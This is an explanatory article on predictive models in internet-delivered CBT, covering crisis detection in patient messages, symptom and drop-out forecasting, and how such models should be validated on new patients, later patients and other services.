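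The researchers started with Qwen 3.5 27B, a large language model that anyone can download, and replaced the part that produces words with one that produces a single number. They had real scores for 3,111 training users, but few were low. To get more low-scoring examples, they asked a stronger model to estimate scores for people who had not filled in the questionnaire, and kept the 521 with estimates below 10. They then added 1,892 users whose scores their own partly trained model had estimated. The added data made the model more accurate for low scores.

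For 422 users whose data was not used to build the model, its estimates were off by an average of 3.98 points and had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores. Guessing the average for everyone would be off by about 5.1 points if scores follow a bell curve, so using a week of conversation removed roughly a fifth of the error. At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 64%. About 91% of the users the model flagged scored 10 or more, but flagging everyone would have been right for 80%.

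Slingshot AI wants to use the model for people who don't fill in questionnaires, but the researchers could only check it on people who did. Gaps in questionnaires are rarely random, so the model's accuracy for people who don't fill them in is unknown. Slingshot AI funded the study and employs the researchers, who own shares in the company. Neither the conversations nor the training code is public.

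### Following one person over time

Each Ash user contributed one questionnaire score, so the study shows how well the model distinguishes between people, but not whether it can detect when someone is getting better or worse. Tieleman and colleagues suggest that their estimates could support tracking, but acknowledge that they would first have to test the estimates against changes within the same person. They also note that the average error is close to 5 points, a change that clinicians usually consider meaningful.

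A model can distinguish well between patients and still be useless for tracking changes in one patient. If it estimated a score of 15 for Anna every week, it would be off by only 1.2 points on average, but it would never show the rise to 17 in week 4.

In *LongCounsel-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) tested existing methods for this weakness. Real counselling transcripts with a score for every session are rarely available, so they used language models to write transcripts for 7,749 simulated clients, with five sessions each. They took each client's sequence of depression scores from real people. The scores are on the PHQ-8, which runs from 0 to 24. The table shows average errors on the main dataset, in PHQ-8 points.

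| Method | Error in each score | Error in the change between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone, without reading the text | 3.90 | 2.48 |
| Most accurate method for single scores | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Most accurate text method for changes | 2.96 | 2.71 |

Every method estimated single scores better than a constant guess, but none estimated changes better than assuming that nothing had changed. This is partly because an estimated change combines the errors of two score estimates, which cancel only if they are similar, for instance if the model puts a client 3 points too low both times. Also, 77% of the variation in scores was between clients, so a method could do well on single scores by distinguishing generally more depressed clients from less depressed ones.

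When a score changed by 5 points or more, methods that used only the current session got the direction right 72 to 83% of the time. But a therapist doesn't know in advance which clients have changed that much. On the main dataset, no method detected more than a third of the moves across the cut-off of 10 in either direction.

Letting a method read earlier sessions made some of these problems worse. The estimates became steadier and missed more recoveries. Among simulated clients who had improved by about 7 points, one method's average estimate of the improvement shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4, probably because the earlier sessions described symptoms the client no longer had. Simulated clients may describe their symptoms more neatly than real ones, so these results might be optimistic. Anyone selling a tool that tracks patients through their messages should have to show that it does better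 than assuming no change, using real patients with repeated scores.

### Finding a crisis in a message

Predicting an outcome means estimating a score that the patient will report weeks later, and her messages may contain few hints of it. Detecting a crisis is a different task, which involves deciding from what a message says now whether staff should read it before the others in the queue. In Anna's service, therapists have 48 hours on weekdays to answer, so a message she sends on Friday evening might wait until Tuesday.

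*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the American telehealth company Cerebral used to detect any sign of suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-harm in patients' chat messages. A filter first looked for any of 275 words and phrases common in crises, such as "hopelessness". Messages that contained one went to a logistic regression, which used TF-IDF weights for phrases of one to five words. Every ten minutes, a program posted the messages the regression flagged to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them and marked each flag as right or wrong.

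Swaminathan and colleagues had only 1,202 labelled messages to train the final version of their system, which flags patient messages that suggest a crisis. In October 2022, it processed 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% were crises. It detected 97.5% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its flags were correct. That works out at about 26 flags a day, nine of them false. Specialists typically assessed flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system was introduced, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average.

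The reported sensitivity is probably too high. Specialists checked every flagged message, but the team learned of a missed crisis only if other staff noticed and reported it. One table also lists 28 crises among the messages the filter stopped, which would limit sensitivity to 95%, but the error analysis lists only four. The nine hours may include routine messages too, so the time saved for patients in crisis is uncertain. Still, a simple model with little training data evidently got urgent messages to specialists quickly.

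Specificity depends heavily on the choice of test messages. In an earlier test, the same kind of model had a specificity of only 12%, because many of the harmless messages came from patients who were about to have a crisis. These messages were much harder to classify than ones like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a fine-tuned language model on 169,181 group chats from 2024. The researchers all work or have worked for Supportiv, the company that runs the chats. A human moderator is present in every chat, and the model alerts them to possible suicidal thoughts. Sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity 90.5%, but only 46% of the flags were correct, which means about 40 false flags a day. When a user was actively suicidal, moderators asked about it an average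 of 71 seconds after the flag. The researchers treated the moderators' decisions as the truth, even though the moderators had seen the flags. A disclosure that the model and the moderator both missed would therefore count as a true negative.

Newer systems do very well on prepared tests. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% for a specialised filter on 1,800 simulated messages. A general-purpose safety filter from OpenAI had a sensitivity of only 41.9%. If crises were as rare in practice as at Cerebral, about 60% of the specialised filter's flags would be false.

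Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, had a large language model read each conversation with the chatbot Sona after it ended. On an outside test set, the model flagged all 58 conversations in which someone was actively suicidal and 2 of 309 that contained no sign of a crisis. The researchers left out ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to judge. In a study of 650 users, clinicians first tried to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people concerned. A service can choose when to send a questionnaire but not when someone will write about suicide, and eight of the 50 alerts that came from conversations arrived at the weekend, when the clinical team was off duty.

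Finding missed crises takes extra work because nobody can reread every message. For *Beyond Simulations*, the developers of Ash sampled 20,000 real conversations and had a second language model label each one four times. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that this model had flagged but the app's detector had missed. Any service could do this with a sample of its messages, but it should use the same rule each time to choose conversations for review. The Ash team required one flag out of four in September and three out of four in December, so fewer misses in December would not prove that the detector had improved. This method also can't find messages that both the second model and the detector miss.

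### When the therapist's words give the answer away

A model that reads both sides of a conversation may learn mostly from the professional's side. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) showed this for a widely used collection of interviews about depression. The interviewer's follow-up questions depended on the participant's answers, and a model could identify depressed people from those questions.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on three collections of interviews, training some models on only the participant's words and others on only the interviewer's. On the Italian collection, one type of model had an average F1 score of 0.79 with the participants' words and 0.98 with the interviewers'. In the English interviews, the models relied on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy?" This shortcut didn't always work on new interviews. On one held-out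 test set, the same type of model scored 0.53 with the interviewer's words and 0.68 with the participant's.

Something similar could happen in internet CBT. Anna's therapist sees her scores, so he may write longer, more worried messages after a bad week. A model that uses these messages could predict a poor outcome from his concern, and its forecast would then repeat what he already thinks. If he later changed how he writes, the forecasts could change even though Anna's condition had not. The Stockholm researchers removed automatic messages but combined the text of patients and therapists, so even the small signal they found might come partly from the therapists.

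Developers should label every message with its sender and train three models, one on the patient's words, one on the therapist's and one on both. If the therapist-only model does as well as the others, they should leave out the therapist's text. They should also remove copied homework questions, because these show which module a patient has reached.

### Silence and ordinary messages

A worrying message is evidence of risk, but a message without warning signs is poor evidence that a patient is safe. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* examines the descriptions that telehealth patients wrote of their main problem when they joined. It includes 42 patients who had suicidal thoughts with a plan, but whose descriptions contained no explicit sign of risk that GPT-4 could find. GPT-4 predicted a plan for two of them, which isn't surprising given how the cases were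 selected, but clinicians who read the same descriptions identified only 22% on average.

A model can use the number and length of a patient's messages as log variables, but a detector that reads text cannot assess a patient who writes nothing. For such a patient, it should output "no text this week", not "low risk".

Services should also keep asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts. In Glasner and colleagues' study, 234 of the 284 alerts came from the PHQ-9 item on this and 50 came from conversations. The item misses some people too, but everyone who fills in the questionnaire has the same chance to answer it.

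### Idioms and other languages

People often describe suicidal thoughts indirectly. Cerebral's filter missed messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist" because its list didn't include them. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four language models detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis statements but only 14% of indirect ones, such as "don't know how much longer". Newer models have replaced those four, and the test had only 17 scenarios, so the gap between direct and indirect language is more informative than the percentages.

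Developers can add missed phrases to a list or use them as examples in a prompt. They can also check performance in groups who may write differently, as Swaminathan and colleagues did for patients aged 18 to 21, who might use more slang. Sensitivity was 98%, but the group had only about 40 crises, so the true figure could be as low as 87%.

A model's accuracy can differ greatly between groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite a model that estimated depression from Facebook posts. Its estimates correlated at 0.39 with the real scores of white participants, the group it was trained on, but at only 0.13 with those of Black participants. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a review of 25 studies, calls for more linguistic and cultural diversity in the data.

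Translation may help when a model handles English better than the patient's language. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), researchers transcribed calls automatically and found that translating the transcripts into English did not make the models less accurate. They warn that they tested only one sample and one translation program. Less severe suicidal thoughts were harder to identify than high risk. The callers were probably speaking their own language, so the result doesn't cover patients who write to a therapist in a second language. These patients may have a smaller vocabulary and may translate idioms word for word. A service with many such patients needs to check a sample of their messages separately, with a reader who knows their first language.

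### When the model changes

Many services will use a language model that another company runs. That company can update or withdraw the model, or a vendor can switch to a cheaper one, and therapists might notice only a change in the number of alerts.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how three language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, but at these rates a service that replaced GPT-5 with Claude would get about 50% more alerts from the same patients.

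Contracts can require the vendor to use a dated version of the model, like the one used in the study of adolescents' keyboard entries, and to announce any change in advance. The prompt needs the same protection, because rewording it can also change what the model flags. Before accepting a new version, the service can run both versions on a fixed set of its own labelled messages and compare the flags. It could also run an openly available model, such as the one that Tieleman and colleagues started from, on its own computers. Nobody outside the service could then replace the model, and patients' messages wouldn't have to be sent to a vendor.

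## Predicting who will leave treatment

When a patient stops logging in, her therapist no longer receives her messages or scores. A model can estimate how likely a patient is to stop. To use the estimate, staff need to know what the developers counted as leaving and whether staying would help the patient.

### Different reasons, similar logs

A forecast of the final symptom score can't replace a drop-out model, because patients can leave with a good score or stay to the end with a bad one. Simon, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, asked German patients why they had left an eight-module programme. Of the 103 who dropped out, 38 answered the survey. About 65% of them blamed distractions in daily life, 46% had found it hard to resume after a break, and 44% thought the programme wasn't helping their sleep. Across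 this survey and the trial's routine follow-ups, 8 to 10% said they had stopped because they had improved enough. That share could be quite different among those who didn't reply.

Zantvoort (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Dropout Predictions for Personalizing Digital Mental Health Interventions*, calls people who need less than the full programme "good leavers" and notes that extra support would be wasted on them. *Design, Implement, Sustain*, a review of programmes for binge eating, describes a U-shaped pattern in which people with mild symptoms often leave because they have recovered, and people with severe symptoms often leave because they disengage.

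An engagement log rarely separates patients who leave because they have recovered from those who leave because they are too depressed to continue. Patients in both groups can finish five modules and stop in week 6. Their last questionnaire scores may distinguish them, so a drop-out forecast is much more useful alongside the latest score.

### Ten patients, five drop-out rates

Suppose Anna's programme has ten modules, and ten other invented patients have just reached the end of their twelve weeks.

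| Patient | Modules completed | Last login | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 10 | Week 12 | Finished |
| Carl | 10 | Week 12 | Finished |
| Dina | 10 | Week 7 | Finished early |
| Erik | 8 | Week 12 | Ran out of time |
| Farah | 7 | Week 12 | Ran out of time |
| Gus | 5 | Week 6 | Felt better and stopped |
| Hana | 5 | Week 6 | Felt worse and stopped |
| Ivan | 4 | Week 12 | Answered every questionnaire but stopped opening modules |
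| Jo | 3 | Week 4 | Started a new job |
| Kim | 1 | Week 1 | Never got going |

Researchers have used all of the following definitions, or close variants of them.

| Who counts as a drop-out | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed 0 or 1 module | Kim | 10% |
| Treatment ended earlier than planned, according to the therapist | Gus, Hana, Jo, Kim | 40% |
| Completed fewer than 7 modules | Gus, Hana, Ivan, Jo, Kim | 50% |
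| Last login before day 56 | Dina, Gus, Hana, Jo, Kim | 50% |
| Completed fewer than 10 modules | All except Bea, Carl and Dina | 70% |

Two of the definitions give a drop-out rate of 50%, but they count different people as drop-outs. The login rule counts Dina, who finished everything, but not Ivan, who stopped doing the modules in week 4.

Drop-out rates vary just as widely in real data. In *Defining and reporting treatment dropout in blended therapy for mental health*, Eicher, Fenski and colleagues (2026) applied five definitions to 147 patients who had combined face-to-face therapy with online modules. The rate was 92% when they counted everyone who had not finished all the assigned modules, 67% when they relied on the therapist's judgement, and 48% when they counted only patients whom the therapist judged to have dropped out and who had finished fewer than half their modules. The 48%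 is misleading because that definition left 40% of patients unclassified, such as people who had stopped therapy early but done most of their modules. Of the patients it did classify, 81% were drop-outs. Drop-outs were significantly more depressed than completers at the six-month follow-up under only two of the five definitions.

Time limits also affect the measured drop-out rate. Simon and colleagues counted anyone who had not completed seven modules within twelve weeks as a drop-out, which gave a rate of 44%. They counted 130 patients as completers, but 144 eventually finished all eight modules, so at least 14 of the "drop-outs" completed the whole programme.

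### What a service can predict at intake

In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, published in October 2026, Sapkota, Dear and colleagues studied 9,057 clients of a public service in Saskatchewan, Canada, who took a five-lesson internet CBT course with therapist support between 2013 and 2024. They treated early drop-out (0 or 1 lesson) and completion (all five) as separate outcomes. Only 6.3% of clients left early, while 64.8% completed the course and 28.9% stopped in between.

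The models used only what clients reported before starting, such as age, education, ethnicity, employment and whether their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores were 10 or higher. Age was one of the clearest predictors of completing the course. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for a 50-year-old as for an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Clients with a university degree were also more likely to finish, and those with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more were less likely to. Only 52% of Indigenous clients finished, compared with 66% of White clients, and a gap remained after the researchers accounted for the other variables. Younger clients, Indigenous clients and those without a degree were also more likely to leave early, but a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more made no clear difference to whether clients left early.

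Sapkota and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data on clients from 2013 to 2021, then validated the models temporally by applying them unchanged to 2,547 clients from 2022 to 2024.

| | Completed all five lessons | Left after 0 or 1 lesson |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 2013–2021 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| AUC, 2022–2024 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Predicted rate, 2022–2024 | 66.9% | 5.9% |
| Actual rate, 2022–2024 | 62.4% | 6.9% |

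The completion model ranked later clients as accurately as earlier ones, but it overestimated how many of them would finish. Completion had fallen from 71% in 2013–2019 to 60% from 2020 onwards. The cause of the fall is unclear, because in 2020 the service began sending questionnaires every week instead of with each lesson, and the pandemic may also have changed who applied.

The early drop-out model did worse. It exaggerated the differences in risk between clients, and its probabilities were hardly more accurate than giving everybody the same 6.9% risk. If staff had called the fifth of clients with the highest predicted risk, about 510 people, they would have reached roughly 60 of the 176 who left early. Calling 510 clients at random would have reached about 35.

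Sapkota and colleagues advise against using these characteristics alone to decide who gets closer monitoring. They are especially cautious about ethnicity because a lower completion rate among Indigenous clients may reflect barriers in the service, and singling these clients out could reinforce inequities.

### Forecasts that update as patients log in

Patients' behaviour in the first week of treatment usually predicts drop-out better than the intake form does. In Simon and colleagues' study, none of the intake variables predicted drop-out, but each extra day a patient took to finish the first module raised the odds of leaving by 16%, and each extra sleep diary entry in the first week lowered them by 27%. Zantvoort found a similar pattern among 3,654 users of eating disorder prevention programmes, where models using intake questionnaires had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.66, compared with 0.72 to 0.80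 for models using logs from the first week. The most useful predictor in the questionnaires was whether users had filled in the optional parts.

*Adherence Forecasting for Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Côté-Allard, Pham and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that can update its forecast every day, built with data from 342 Norwegian patients treated for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. The model's inputs are whether the patient logged in each day and for how long. A small neural network compares the days with one another and learns how much weight to give each. The researchers trained it on records of every length from 7 to 42 days, so a service can use the same model throughout that period.

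Patients counted as staying if they logged in at least eight times, for more than a minute each time, over at least 56 days. By that standard, 30% dropped out. The rate rose to 49% when the researchers required twelve longer logins and to 74% when they required sixteen. They had excluded 56 patients who logged in no more than once. Counting them as drop-outs would raise the 30% to 39%.

The network's balanced accuracy was clearly above 65% by day 11 and above 70% by day 20. The margins of error come from 20 repeated training runs, so they leave out most of the uncertainty from testing on only 242 patients, about 70 of whom dropped out. With so few patients, chance could easily move balanced accuracy by six points in either direction. Dropout also gets easier to predict as time passes, because by day 42 a patient with eight logins has already met one of the two main conditions and only needs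 to come back after day 56.

Côté-Allard and colleagues didn't compare the network with a simple rule such as "no login for seven days", so we don't know how much it improves on one. In principle, the network could detect that Hana's visits had shrunk from forty minutes to five even though she was still logging in. It also produces a probability, so staff could start with the patients most likely to leave. But both methods would miss Ivan, who logs in every Sunday to fill in his questionnaires. A rule based on the last module opened would flag him.

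Evidence from programmes for quitting smoking suggests that complex models and extra information about each person may add little to predictions of drop-out. In *Can a Single Variable Predict Early Dropout From Digital Health Interventions?*, Bricker, Miao and colleagues (2023) used data from 4,529 people in four such programmes. A logistic regression on the number of logins on each of the first seven days had AUCs of 0.94, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.60 in the four programmes. Neural networks and other complex models did not do significantly better, and adding 13 facts about each person did not significantly improve the predictions either.

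The high figures need a caveat because the outcome was defined partly from the first week's logins. The researchers used complete login histories to identify a group of users who were active in that week and did almost nothing afterwards, and the outcome was whether a user belonged to this group. The forecast also comes just as these people are leaving. Zantvoort notes that all three studies with an AUC above 0.90 left little or no time to act.

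A service can compare the seven-day rule with the model on its own past records. It would count the patients the rule would have flagged by day 20, set the model's cut-off to flag the same number, and check which group included more people who left without improving.

### Whether staying in treatment helps

Preventing drop-out is worth the effort only if patients benefit from staying. Patients who complete more modules tend to improve more, but the improvement may have come first, as with Hammerfald and colleagues' finding. Patients may also stop because they feel better and no longer need the next lesson.

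In *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, Luo, Inoue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cause from effect using data from RESiLIENT, a Japanese trial of a CBT app for people with mild depressive symptoms. They studied 298 participants whose version of the app taught behavioural activation, which means planning enjoyable activities to lift one's mood. This version had seven lessons, roughly one a week, and a worksheet for planning and recording each activity.

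The researchers estimated how lessons, symptoms, motivation and difficulties in life affected one another over time, then used these estimates to simulate what would have happened if everyone had followed a particular pattern of lessons. "Many" meant at least four lessons by week 3, or at least three more by week 6. The table shows how much lower the average PHQ-9 score would have been under each pattern than if everyone had completed few lessons throughout. The last row is calculated from the published differences between the other patterns.

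| Lessons completed | Week 6 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Many early, few later | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Few early, many later | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Many throughout | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

Completing many lessons early had a statistically significant benefit at both times, but catching up later did not. People who kept going after a strong start did not do clearly better than those who slowed down. Completing more worksheets was linked to lower scores at week 6, but the difference was no longer clear by week 26.

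This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it isn't proof. Nobody assigned participants to do more or fewer lessons, and the adjustment covers only what the trial measured. The adjustment also works better for later lessons than for early ones, because it took account of symptoms at the start and in week 3 but not in between. It can't rule out that people who felt better in week 1 then did more lessons in weeks 2 and 3, which would inflate the effect that looks strongest. The participants also had no therapist and milder symptoms than Anna, and an average difference of 1.5 points is small compared with the 6 points that count as reliable change.

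If the early effect is real, a service should concentrate on getting patients through the lessons that teach the main skills. It has much less reason to urge patients who are already well to continue to the last module. Sapkota and colleagues likewise say that a routine service need not aim for every client to finish.

### What staff can do with a drop-out forecast

Automatic reminders are the cheapest response, but 44% of patients in Simon and colleagues' programme still counted as drop-outs, even though the programme sent every patient up to three prompts to start or complete the next module.

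More guidance may help patients complete treatment. In the same trial, 61% of patients who received written feedback after each module completed the programme, compared with 53% of those who had only an introductory and a final call and 43% of those who could ask a coach for help whenever they wanted. These differences could be due to chance, since the last two groups had only 32 and 53 patients. Interviews suggested that some patients in the third group needed support but never asked for it, so staff probably have to offer it first.

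Two Finnish trials tested adding scheduled phone calls to internet CBT for depression. Pihlaja, Lahti and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled Telephone Support for Internet Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, offered the calls to patients at risk of dropping out, reasoning that calling everyone would take too much staff time. The calls led to greater improvement in symptoms in that group. *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* (Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which randomly assigned 101 patients in routine care to treatment with or without the calls. More of the patients assigned calls reached the middle of treatment and completed it, but their symptoms did not improve more than the other patients' did.

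The second trial suggests that contacting patients can raise completion without reducing depression. However, with about 50 patients in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The contrast between the trials supports calling patients at risk, but the trials studied separate groups of patients, and neither compared choosing patients with a model against choosing them with a simple rule.

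None of the twelve earlier studies of drop-out prediction that Zantvoort reviewed had used its model in care. In one study, of a lifestyle programme, the developers decided that their random forest was too expensive to run and gave staff a simple activity index instead. Drop-out then fell from 54% to 19%, but there was no control group, so other changes in the programme or its users may explain some or all of the fall.

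The right contact also depends on why someone is leaving. Jo has started a new job and may need a pause and a later deadline. A call on the day she planned to resume could help with the difficulty that many of Simon and colleagues' patients described. Hana is getting worse, so her therapist should phone to ask whether the treatment suits her, not just urge her to open module 6.

Gus has recovered, and the service could make it easier for him to leave. His therapist could suggest skipping to the module on preventing relapse, agree on an end date and send one more PHQ-9 a month later. The service would then have a final score for him, and he would know how to come back if he needed to.

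## Checking that the model works on new patients

The value of testing a model on new patients depends on which records the developers hold back from training and what they compare the forecasts with. A careful developer makes five checks, starting with the easiest, and revises the model if it fails one.

### Split by patient, not by questionnaire

Suppose Anna's service has twelve weekly questionnaires from each of 1,000 former patients, and treatment failed for half of the patients. Each of the 12,000 rows of data contains one week's score, the patient's date of birth and postcode, and the final outcome. Consider a useless model that ignores the scores. For every test row, it looks for a training row with the same date of birth and postcode and copies the outcome. If it finds no match, it picks one of the two outcomes at random.

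The developer sets aside a fifth of the rows for testing.

| | Questionnaires chosen at random | Patients chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows | 2,400 | 2,400, from 200 patients |
| Test rows with a match in the training data | 2,400 | 0 |
| Correct predictions | 2,400 (100%) | About 1,200 (50%) |

If the developer picks the test questionnaires at random, almost every patient will also have questionnaires in the training data, so the model can match a test questionnaire to a patient whose outcome was in that data. It can't do that for Anna, whose outcome isn't known yet.

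Age, starting score, diagnosis and education rarely change during treatment, and together they can identify most patients in a dataset of this size. A random forest that receives them in every row can memorise which patients' treatment failed, even if nobody intended it to.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, define data leakage as information from model development getting into the test, and say that no participant should be in both the training and the test data. Patients who return for a second course of treatment often get a new record number, so a service should also check that one person's courses are either all in the training data or all in the test data.

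### Prepare the data inside the training set

Before training, developers fill in missing values, rescale variables and often drop those that seem unrelated to the outcome. If they do this with all the patients and split the data afterwards, the test patients have already influenced the model.

Choosing variables using all the patients, including the test patients, can make a worthless model look good. Suppose a developer has 100 patients and 1,000 variables that are unrelated to the outcome. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the variables will correlate with the outcome by chance. If the developer picks those 50 using all 100 patients, the same chance correlations will be present in the test patients, and the model will seem to predict the outcome. Picking variables using only the training patients avoids this, because their chance correlations disappear in the test patients.

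With cross-validation, the developer has to repeat every preparatory step each time a different group of patients becomes the test group. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models, of which 110 used cross-validation. The developers of only 25 of those 110 had either repeated the choice of variables and settings within cross-validation or fixed the variables in advance.

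### Compare with forecasts that need no model

Next week's score can be forecast without machine learning by assuming it will equal either this week's score or the patient's average so far. For Anna, these forecasts are 17 and 15. A model is useful for predicting next week's score only if it is more accurate than both.

Two simple forecasts, repeating a person's last score and using the average of their earlier scores, are harder to beat than they sound. In the German panel that Wang and colleagues studied, people's monthly PHQ-9 scores typically varied by 2.6 points around their own average. If those averages are stable, repeating last month's score has a typical error of 3.7 points, because both months vary, while using the average of five earlier months has a typical error of 2.9. A model with a typical error of 3.3 points would therefore beat the first forecast but lose to the second,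 so a developer who reports only one comparison may be leaving out the less favorable one.

The average score from five earlier months would also have a high correlation with the next score, about 0.87. But like a constant estimate of 15 for Anna, it can't predict that anyone is about to get worse.

Scores tend to fall during treatment, so a patient's average is often too high a prediction, and the latest score is harder for a model to beat. For a model that predicts treatment failure, the developer can use the latest score as a simple rule by assuming that the final score will be the same. Anna's score of 17 is above the cut-off and has not halved from 16, so the rule predicts failure.

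### Test on later patients

Services change over time as they take on different patients, hire new therapists and rewrite treatment modules. Temporal validation, which tests a model on patients treated later than those it learned from, shows whether the model still predicts well after such changes. A random split can't show this because it mixes earlier and later patients in both the training and test sets.

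Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, trained their models on 1,434 patients treated at the Stockholm clinic between 2008 and 2017 and tested them on the 356 most recent, treated between 2017 and 2019. Of these 1,790 patients, 858 had depression, 469 panic disorder and 463 social anxiety. A patient counted as improved if the symptom score fell by at least 40% (30% for social anxiety) or ended below a remission cut-off. The models used only information available before treatment, so a service could use them to decide what to offer a patient at the start.

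The main set of 56 variables combined patients' answers at screening with data from Swedish national registers on diagnoses, prescriptions, income and employment. The researchers also calculated polygenic scores from DNA samples. Each score adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on one trait, such as the risk of panic disorder. They used only the training data to decide how to fill in missing values, rescale variables and select which ones to use.

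| Model | AUC on later patients |
|---|---|
| 293 polygenic scores | 0.512 |
| Diagnosis alone | 0.625 |
| Simple regression on 28 screening answers | 0.695 |
| Tuned regression on all 56 variables | 0.732 |
| Random forest on all 56 variables | 0.749 |
| Several models combined, with polygenic scores | 0.747 |

Predictions from the genetic data were no better than chance. The random forest beat the simple regression with a p-value of 0.04, but this was one of 21 comparisons between models, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. In cross-validation on the earlier patients, the random forest had the lowest AUC of the models using all 56 variables. There is little reason to think it is the best of these models, although the larger set of variables may well help a little.

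The choice of outcome affected performance more than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers retrained one model to predict remission alone, its AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.685 for a sufficient fall in symptoms. Patients with mild symptoms are already close to the remission cut-off, so a model can predict remission largely from starting severity.

The models ranked later patients at least as accurately as earlier ones, but the probabilities they predicted were too optimistic. In the training group 63.7% of patients improved, compared with 56.7% in the later group. Kravchenko and colleagues attribute the drop to the clinic accepting more severely ill patients as internet treatment became established. The drop-out models from Saskatchewan had a similar problem when completion rates fell.

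The study has two limitations. The researchers left out 525 patients without a final score, about a fifth of the original group, because imputing their outcomes would have leaked information. The forecasts made before treatment also explained only 38% of the variation in final scores. The clinic's 2024 models explained 54% or more at week 4, though they were tested partly on imputed outcomes.

### Test at another service

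External validation means testing a finished model, without retraining it, on patients from somewhere else. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, January 2024) is a well-known warning about skipping this check. The researchers used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with outcomes for 1,513 patients, and predicted from 217 variables whether each patient would be in remission after four weeks.

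| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 72% |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% |

Models trained on one trial and tested on another did better than chance in only three of 20 pairings. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the data lacked important information such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depend on details of each trial that a model can't learn from another trial. The groups did differ, since 47% of patients in their first episode went into remission, compared with 24% of older adults.

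A simpler explanation may be that the models had too many variables, as Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) argued in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*. The trial of first-episode patients had 152 remissions, fewer than one for each variable. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) supports this explanation. A model trained on 384 patients with 33 informative variables worked on new patients, while one trained on 1,414 patients with many uninformative variables added did not.

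Meehan and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for sample size, an older one of at least 10 patients with the predicted event for every variable and a newer one of at least 20. Every variable the developer tried counts, even those the final model doesn't use. A service with 6,000 former patients, of whom about 250 deteriorated, could try 25 variables by the older rule and 12 by the newer one. That is enough for weekly scores and a few counts from the engagement log, but not for everything the platform records.

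Newer external validations are more encouraging, though none of them tests a weekly warning system. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), models predicting remission in psychosis had a balanced accuracy of 63.5 to 65.7% when trained on either of two cohorts and tested on the other. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 366 hospital patients and tested it on nine other groups. Its estimates of depression severity correlated with the actual scores at 0.48 to 0.73. This task was much easier than forecasting, because the model estimated severity at the time of the assessment and one of its five variables was a rating of how well people were functioning.

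The most relevant test comes from Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026), *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They trained a regression on 923 participants in two German trials, using twelve facts known before treatment, then used it to predict improvement in 666 participants in three other trials. To check the predictions, they plotted actual against predicted improvement and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means that when patients' predicted improvement differs by 2 points, their actual improvement also differs by 2 points on average.

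The slopes were 0.77, 0.84 and 1.69. In the trial with the slope of 1.69, patients had started much more depressed than those in the training data (18.6 against 11.2 on the PHQ-9). Patients there who were predicted to improve by 4 points improved by about 2 on average, while those predicted to improve by 10 points improved by about 12. Yet predicted and actual improvement were most closely related in this trial, with an *R*² of 0.55 compared with 0.14 and 0.19 in the others, so the model put patients in a sensible order even though it predicted the wrong amounts of improvement.

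Schefft and colleagues also tested using the model to decide whom to treat. Denying internet CBT to the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit led to worse results overall than treating everyone, probably because many of those patients would have benefited.

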